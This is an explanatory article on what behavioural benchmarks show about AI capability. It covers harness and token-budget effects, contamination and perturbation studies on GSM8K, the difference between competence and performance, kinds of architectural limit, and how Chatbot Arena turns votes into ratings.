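# Behavioural benchmarks as measures of AI capability, and whether they can detect architectural limits

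## What a test score is taken to show about an AI system

Behavioural benchmarks are the usual way to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it compares systems by their answers, regardless of how they produced them. Scores have risen steeply, and researchers disagree about what the increase shows. Part of it can come from more training data, more computation or a better test setup, without any change to the model's design. Researchers disagree just as much about failures, which may result from a permanent limit of the design or from something as trivial as a cap on answer length.

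Kearns (2025) says in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. They take a high score on a set of mathematics problems to show that a model can reason mathematically. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care about the ability rather than those particular problems, because the ability determines whether a system can file their taxes or teach their children.

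### How a language model works

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network consists of layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer. The network's architecture is its design, including the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 whose attention layers let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

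Training sets the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as a process in which developers feed the network an immense amount of data and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum. The architecture normally stays the same throughout. Kearns recounts the discovery that prediction improves smoothly, along a power law, if developers increase the number of weights, the data and the computation in the right proportions. A company can therefore raise its scores for years by enlarging one design.

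Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers train "reasoning" models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token of that text goes back into the network as input, so a long chain allows many more sequential steps of computation than a single forward pass.

### Four things that can move a score

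A score can change because the architecture changed or because training changed the weights. It can also change with inference compute (the computation spent when a model is used) or with the harness, the software around a model in a test, which some researchers call a scaffold. The harness controls what the model receives as input, what carries over from one step to the next, which tools are available and when the attempt ends.

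The limit on answer length and the rule for extracting the final answer can outweigh every other influence on a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions and varied only the maximum length of the answer. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, which could be mistaken for middling ability, but 59.2% of the answers were cut off by the limit. Verma also applied three different rules for finding the final number to one fixed set of answers, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

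McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget and let them resubmit answers. Scores rose substantially on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge and cybersecurity, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both ability and progress. A score that does not rise with the budget is harder to interpret, because more computation may not help on that task, or a time limit or poor handling of long texts may have prevented it from helping.

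How much the harness contributes is less settled. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among comparable models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in the first harness differed by only 4.9 points. Most such figures come from single runs, however, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran unchanged setups as a control. Across seven models and three harnesses, changing the harness flipped the outcome of a median 13% of 45 hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. Some harness effects were real but depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. The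 effect also depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of how consistently different harnesses rank the same models ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. The harness may therefore affect any score, but the size of its effect on one model and one test is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

A difference between two models' test scores is hard to credit to architecture, because finished models usually differ in data, size and tuning as well as in design. Verma accepts a claim about one architectural component only from a matched comparison, in which nothing else differs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can rarely make such a comparison at full scale.

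### Why behaviour became the usual measure

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) made the classic proposal to judge machines by their behaviour. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wanted to admit machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and a test of behaviour needs no such description. He also raised the objection that a machine might lose because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but set it aside because it would not trouble anyone if a machine could be made to play well. He therefore did not intend failure in the game to be strong evidence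 that a machine cannot think.

There are now practical reasons, as well as the philosophical one, for judging AI systems by their behaviour. Developers disclose little about how they build and evaluate their most advanced models, and many give outsiders no access to the weights. Even the probabilities a model assigns to sentences are often unavailable. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) describes this as a loss, because those probabilities can contain information that prompted answers do not. Behavioural tests also allow comparisons between different kinds of system. Two networks of different designs may have no internal parts worth comparing, but both can take the same test, as can a person.

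Researchers use benchmark scores to find unsolved problems, buyers to choose which system to deploy, and policymakers to follow what the technology can do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says the general public relies on them too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) calls benchmarks critical to the development and governance of models, but reports that few, if any, have established validity.

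The indicators are of three kinds. Measures of task performance count finished work, such as software repairs that pass a set of tests. Reasoning tests use puzzles or problems chosen to require inference more than recall. Measures of user satisfaction record which answers people prefer, or how helpful they find a system. Different kinds of indicator can give conflicting results. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, although it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks.

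### From score to structure

Reasoning, unlike a test score, cannot be observed directly. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that construct. Interpreting a score this way usually takes several steps, each of which can go wrong in its own ways. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) works through the example of a test that asks for the next number in sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13.

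The first inference is from a model's score to its ability at tasks of the kind tested. It holds only if the items are numerous and representative, the scoring rule is sound, and the items were not in the model's training data. If the training data included test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the score may measure memory rather than ability. If the inference holds, a second, independently built benchmark of sequence continuation should rank models in much the same way.

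The next inference is from performance on sequences to reasoning in general. Psychologists base this kind of inference on a theory of how abilities are related. In the theory Freiesleben borrows, reasoning is a weighted combination of narrower tasks (sequences, syllogisms, planning problems), and it should correlate with working memory but hardly at all with emotional intelligence. If the scores of many models show that pattern, it supports the inference. A test can fail by leaving out parts of the construct, the ability it is meant to measure, or by picking up something irrelevant to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) hold in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that such an inference is justified only with a tested theory of the construct. However, the mature theories describe people. Freiesleben starts from them anyway, so that "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning, and concedes that a theory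 fitted to language models may differ. When scores break the expected pattern, the fault may lie in the benchmark or in the theory, and the data alone are not enough to determine which.

Theorists of validity disagree about the final inference, from a general ability to the structure that produces it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a given interpretation and use of the score. Denny Borsboom sets a stricter condition, that the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Only Borsboom's account makes validity depend on what happens inside the system. Freiesleben rejects it for language models at present, in favour of Cronbach and Meehl's, because studies of the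 models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, even a well-validated reasoning benchmark would not show which mechanism produces the reasoning.

An architecture's expressivity is the set of all functions it can compute, over every possible choice of weights. An architectural limit is a claim about that whole set. It says that no choice of weights solves the task, or that none solves it beyond some problem size. A benchmark tests one choice of weights, or a few dozen. A failure shows only that these weights, under these conditions, did not produce the correct answers. A success refutes any claim that the tested system could not solve problems of that size, but it does not show that the system has a general method, because a large enough stored table of answers would earn the same score.

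### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a related problem long before language models existed. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the constraints of actual speech. For example, people who know the grammar still stumble over sentences with several nested clauses because they run short of memory.

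Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines using examples from infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead, but Nim still failed to acquire its syntax. This failure was much better evidence of a missing ability because the vocal tract could no longer explain it.

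*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a language model's performance as how closely its behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and its competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance does not guarantee competence, since a student can pass a test by cheating, and poor performance does not rule it out, since anxiety can make a student who knows the material fail. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter essay, describes a system that successfully classified skin cancers from photographs but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

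It takes more work to show that a model has failed a test despite having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment on grammar in which researchers asked models which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and separately checked which sentence the models assigned the higher probability. The probabilities often showed a better command of grammar than the explicit answers. In another case, people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the models were given a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better.

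A defender could excuse any failure by calling the demand that caused it incidental to the task. This problem arose in a dispute over letter puzzles, where models did well on analogies in the ordinary alphabet and worse when researchers shuffled it. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general analogical ability. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, a separate skill at which the models were weak. The distinction between incidental demands and the ability being tested cannot settle such a case by itself, but it does suggest removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as Nim's teachers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single success or failure does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

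### Four kinds of limit

Even a real failure of competence may have little to do with architecture. People use the word "limit" for four different situations, which a benchmark can't distinguish because they all produce wrong answers.

A system has a limit of representation when no setting of its weights computes the solution. The textbook example is a single unit that adds two weighted inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds a threshold, which cannot compute "one or the other but not both". The threshold cannot be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because the unit must switch on for either input alone. The sum of the weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are present. No choice of weights and threshold avoids this, so no amount of training helps.

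A system has a limit of training when weights that would let it do a task exist but training does not find them. Firestone describes image networks that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture as "elephant", and so seemed unable to classify by shape. When researchers retrained such networks on images whose texture gave no clue to the category, the networks came to use shape, which their design had allowed but their original training had never required.

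A system with a limit of size can solve small problems but not larger ones, where size can mean length, depth or numerical precision. A transformer that must answer at once has a fixed number of layers, and Millière and Rathkopf cite proofs that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass. Such a transformer may still solve short instances, and a chain of thought lets it solve longer ones. The same proof can therefore describe a limit of representation, if the question is whether one fixed network can handle every length, or a limit of size, if the question is which lengths a given network can handle.

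Lastly, the system may lack a component. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model retains nothing from one step of a task to the next except what the harness puts back into its input. A chatbot with no stored record of yesterday's conversation cannot recall it, however capable the network is. An engineer can fix that by adding a memory store, without changing the architecture or the weights.

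## Grade-school mathematics: how scores rose on the same kind of model

GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems for schoolchildren, went from very hard to nearly solved in seventeen months, and the models tested at both ends of that period were transformers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark because language models that matched people on many tasks still made mistakes on problems with several steps. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, including 1,319 in the test set, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the solver must work out that each person gets six. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

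The models in that first study came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Larger models did better, but scores rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, and assuming that only size would change, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> weights to solve 80% of the test, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92%, which the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes as effectively saturating the benchmark.

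### Ways to raise the score without a new design

The 2021 study already contained several other ways to raise the score. One was to train the model to write out its working, an early form of chain of thought. A model with 6 billion weights scored 20.6% when trained this way and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly.

Another way to raise scores was to have the model write many solutions to each problem, 100 in the work of Cobbe and colleagues. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was right, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. This raised the score about as much as making the model 30 times larger. For the smaller model, more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that the score fell, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

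They also took a vote among the top-ranked solutions. Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model reaches the right number in 40% of its attempts and the rest are spread evenly over a dozen wrong numbers. A vote among 100 attempts will almost always pick the right number.

Tools also helped raise scores. The GPT-3 models often made arithmetic mistakes, so a calculator filled in the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a marked form. Even the earliest GSM8K scores therefore measure the performance of a network with a calculator.

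Training on similar problems can have a larger effect than any of these. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B, an open model, scored 44.5% on the full test, while Mathstral, a model of the same size that the same company trained for mathematics, scored 80.1%. Such training may teach arithmetic reasoning in general or only the kind of question on the test, and we cannot tell which from the score.

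### More computation per question

Developers now use written reasoning and repeated attempts on much harder tests. A June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues measured how much extra inference compute improved the scores of six leading models. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though this gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Extra compute added only 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations and the same on the software tasks of SWE-bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large.

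Some of the gain came from letting the models answer more than once. The study counted a question as solved if any submission was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was correct. Splitting one budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average on that exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same split added less than 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with it.

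None of this changed the model's weights, so a newer model's higher score may come partly from a larger budget or a more lenient rule for counting answers. Changes to the harness can have a similar effect, as results on the ARC-AGI puzzles show.

### A freshly written copy of the test

Contamination is one possible explanation for a rising score. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and developers train models on text from the internet, so some models have probably been trained on the test questions and their answers.

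Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning GSM1k, a benchmark modelled on GSM8K, and keeping it private. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem blind. The researchers discarded problems where the answers disagreed, then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

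The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, and three checks suggest they are close. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two older models did about equally well on both tests, and they could not have memorised GSM8K because all their training data predates it.

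Many later models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points. The gap appeared across almost all sizes of the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap.

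Some models scored about as well on the new problems as on the original test, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. Contamination inflated the affected models' scores but did not account for most of them. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many weights.

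### Changed names and numbers

A perturbation test changes features of an existing problem that should not matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 ways. They gave these 5,000 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fell from 87% on the 100 original questions to an average of 79.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o scored almost the same on both, at 95% and 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. One would expect this if models were remembering answers, since a new name doesn't change the answer, but also if the new numbers were harder to work with.

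The researchers also made the problems longer. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a second price drop after 25 minutes, and the hardest adds a discount on large bills. In a further variant, GSM-NoOp, they inserted a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The scores, in percent, were:

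| Model | GSM8K, full test | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.5 | 40.1 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 89.7 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

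The three OpenAI models score within one point of each other on GSM8K, but more than 21 points apart when the problems have two extra clauses. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the convergence of top scores as a loss of discriminative power, because the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that current language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically, and they doubted that more data would help. When they trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause, it improved slightly on problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two added clauses. However, difficulty with longer problems varies widely within one model family. In the table, Gemma 2 27B solved 63.4% of the hardest version and Gemma 2 2B solved 4.5%. Because the weakness shrinks so much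 with model size, it is poor evidence of a limit shared by all transformers.

### Sampling error and larger numbers

Each model's original score came from just 100 questions, so part of the drop may be chance. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If every question is an independent trial with the same probability of success *p*, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

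or 3 percentage points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the model's underlying accuracy, so 90% is compatible with anything from about 84% to 96%.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applies this reasoning to GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o's score ranged from about 91% to 98% across the benchmark's 50 sets of variants. This variation is within the range that chance alone would produce, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking. When they tested whether the drops in score were significant, they treated the score on the original questions as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, which they do not adopt.

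Twenty-one of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical set of variants. Even a count this high could be due to chance, because all the models took the same questions. If the originals happened to be easier, nearly every model would score lower on the variants.

There is good evidence that the original numbers were easier. In the paper's example, the original problem has 62 toys, and the template replaces 62 with a number between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For a Llama model that was better at addition, the estimated gap was 0.8 points.

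Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a better method. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it compares a question with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For Phi-2, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. The only explanation the researchers could find for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral was reliance on patterns learned in training.

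A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, and a drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 templates. Even so, the evidence for a general failure of reasoning is much weaker than it first seemed. GSM1k provides stronger evidence of a drop because it has over 1,200 questions. The standard error of its gap from GSM8K is at most about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points.

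### The irrelevant clause

Sampling error cannot explain the results on GSM-NoOp, where GPT-4o's score fell by almost 32 points. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause usually did not help.

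The models may instead have taken the clause as a hint. People seldom mention irrelevant details in a counting problem, so a reader told that some kiwis are small might suppose that those should not count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. On all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose clauses it judged truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question. On those questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

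For GPT-4o, the rerun used the version that was current when Apple's paper appeared. Its weights had not changed, so the questions, rather than better training, must explain why the drop vanished.

This test is somewhat circular, though, because a language model decided which clauses were fair and may have rejected the ones that mislead language models. Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, often disagreed with the first about which clauses to keep, although the drop was negligible with either selection. Some of Apple's examples are also hard to call ambiguous. One asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. The rerun makes it likely that unclear questions caused much of the original drop, but measuring how much would require testing Apple's own clauses.

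### Rules for invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) also tested the suspicion that models only reproduce familiar patterns of words. If that were true, models should fail when an instruction calls for text unlike anything in their training data. The researchers described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per rule from each of five model setups.

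One experiment gave GPT-4o two prompts containing the same pairs of letters, all rare in English. The first prompt mentioned the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, and the rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical answer. The second presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, and the share was about 57%. Since both prompts contained the rare pairs, their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

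In a harder experiment, models translated sentences by following about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order, and some answers matched the key exactly. Scores fell sharply when the translation had to be mostly digits and punctuation and share no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the open model Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it reasoned in writing first. Every other setup, including Qwen3 without written reasoning, scored 0.07 or less.

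These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only repeat surface patterns, because the rules often required the opposite of the familiar pattern. They support the weaker claim that unfamiliar symbols make a task much harder for a model, even when the instructions are complete. The Qwen3 comparison suggests that some of this difficulty depends on how the model is run.

### Harder mathematics and unpublished designs

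Later results in mathematics also count against the sceptical view. When MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems, appeared, the best models scored about 5% and a computer science PhD student scored around 40%. By 2024 leading models scored above 90%. These problems were public too, so contamination could again explain the gains. It is a much weaker explanation for results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* reports that unreleased models reached gold-medal scores there in 2025. GPT-5, which was publicly available, solved over 67% of problems at a level just below the hardest. It solved every problem at that level at least once in four tries, so its remaining failures there were a matter of reliability.

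Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a further step, which is to test models on open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, using a program to check any proposed solution. Solving one would rule out memorisation, because nobody had the answer, but it would not show how the model found the solution. The model may have combined known methods, as mathematicians do.

Outsiders also cannot be sure how far these later systems share a design with the GPT-3 models of 2021, because the makers of closed models do not fully publish their architectures. Zimmerman and colleagues can give only a "purported" size for GPT-4o, about 1.8 trillion weights. Anyone can download an open model, inspect its layers and check that Mathstral has the same structure as Mistral 7B, or that Qwen3 runs on the same network with and without written reasoning. No outsider can do this for GPT-4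 or o1-preview. Their high scores show what those systems can do, but not how much of the improvement came from changes to the architecture.

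## User ratings: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many chatbot requests, such as those for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, have no single right answer, so they can't be scored against an answer key like a mathematics benchmark. Developers therefore also ask users which answers they like. These ratings are a valid measure of satisfaction, but satisfaction can rise or fall without any change in what a system can do.

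The best-known public source of such ratings is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in April 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In June 2026 the company behind it, also called Arena, reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the site's original form, in which the visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, they tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it.

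A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry method, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports. It gives each model a positive number π for its strength, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = π<sub>A</sub>/(π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It then puts them on the scale of the Elo system, familiar from chess, where a rating *R* equals 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(π) plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

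P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the comparisons. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. A rating of 1500 therefore does not stand for a fixed amount of ability.

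The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number describes a model's strength on every kind of prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from sport to explain the problem. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, we can't infer whether Tom would beat Ronald at tennis. The mix of prompts on the site has also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. The site had meanwhile almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so their ratings are based on an older mix of prompts.

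### What a vote can register

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not whether they preferred it for being correct, long, neatly formatted or friendly. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for length and formatting, called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the calculation that turns votes into ratings. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length, so the models' ratings depend less on it.

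Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control on, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Controlling for length can also remove some real quality from the rating, because an answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that does not, and may also be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

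Votes also vary with the tone of an answer. Arena had a language model label each answer's tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate a 100-point lead predicts. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These figures don't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, since better answers may also tend to be more cheerful.

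Voters can reward correctness only as far as they can recognise it, and few will check every claim in a long answer. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. It used AI search agents to check over 2 million claims from real conversations, and judged 87% of those from ordinary text chats to be true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models by votes lost points as the ranking gave accuracy more weight. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of usefulness, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims.

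A vote also cannot reflect what happens after it is cast, such as whether the advice worked or the program crashed a week later. The vote contains no information about how the model produced its answer.

People's standards change too. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so stricter new visitors cannot fully explain it. It remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty.

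Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. By this measure, people were no more satisfied with much better models. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so users' rising standards do little harm to the ranking.

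### Private tests and selective publication

Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million comparisons and found that some developers had advantages unrelated to the quality of their models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Developers could enter several versions of an unreleased model anonymously, see how each performed and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

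Choosing the best score among several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which voters and prompts the version happened to get. If 27 identical copies each received a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points above the true value.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the scores do not really differ. That is true, but a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

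The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are hard to rely on because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ in strength, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to just under 52%. This gain shrinks after release as new votes come in.

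New votes do not remove the advantage of a version that really is better at winning votes. LMArena sees nothing wrong with that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether Chatbot Arena does so depends on how closely a model's ability to win votes matches the abilities people want from it elsewhere.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also receive useful data from the site, since they can see the prompts people send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Some of the difference arose because the site showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena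 replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

Access to the prompts could help because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

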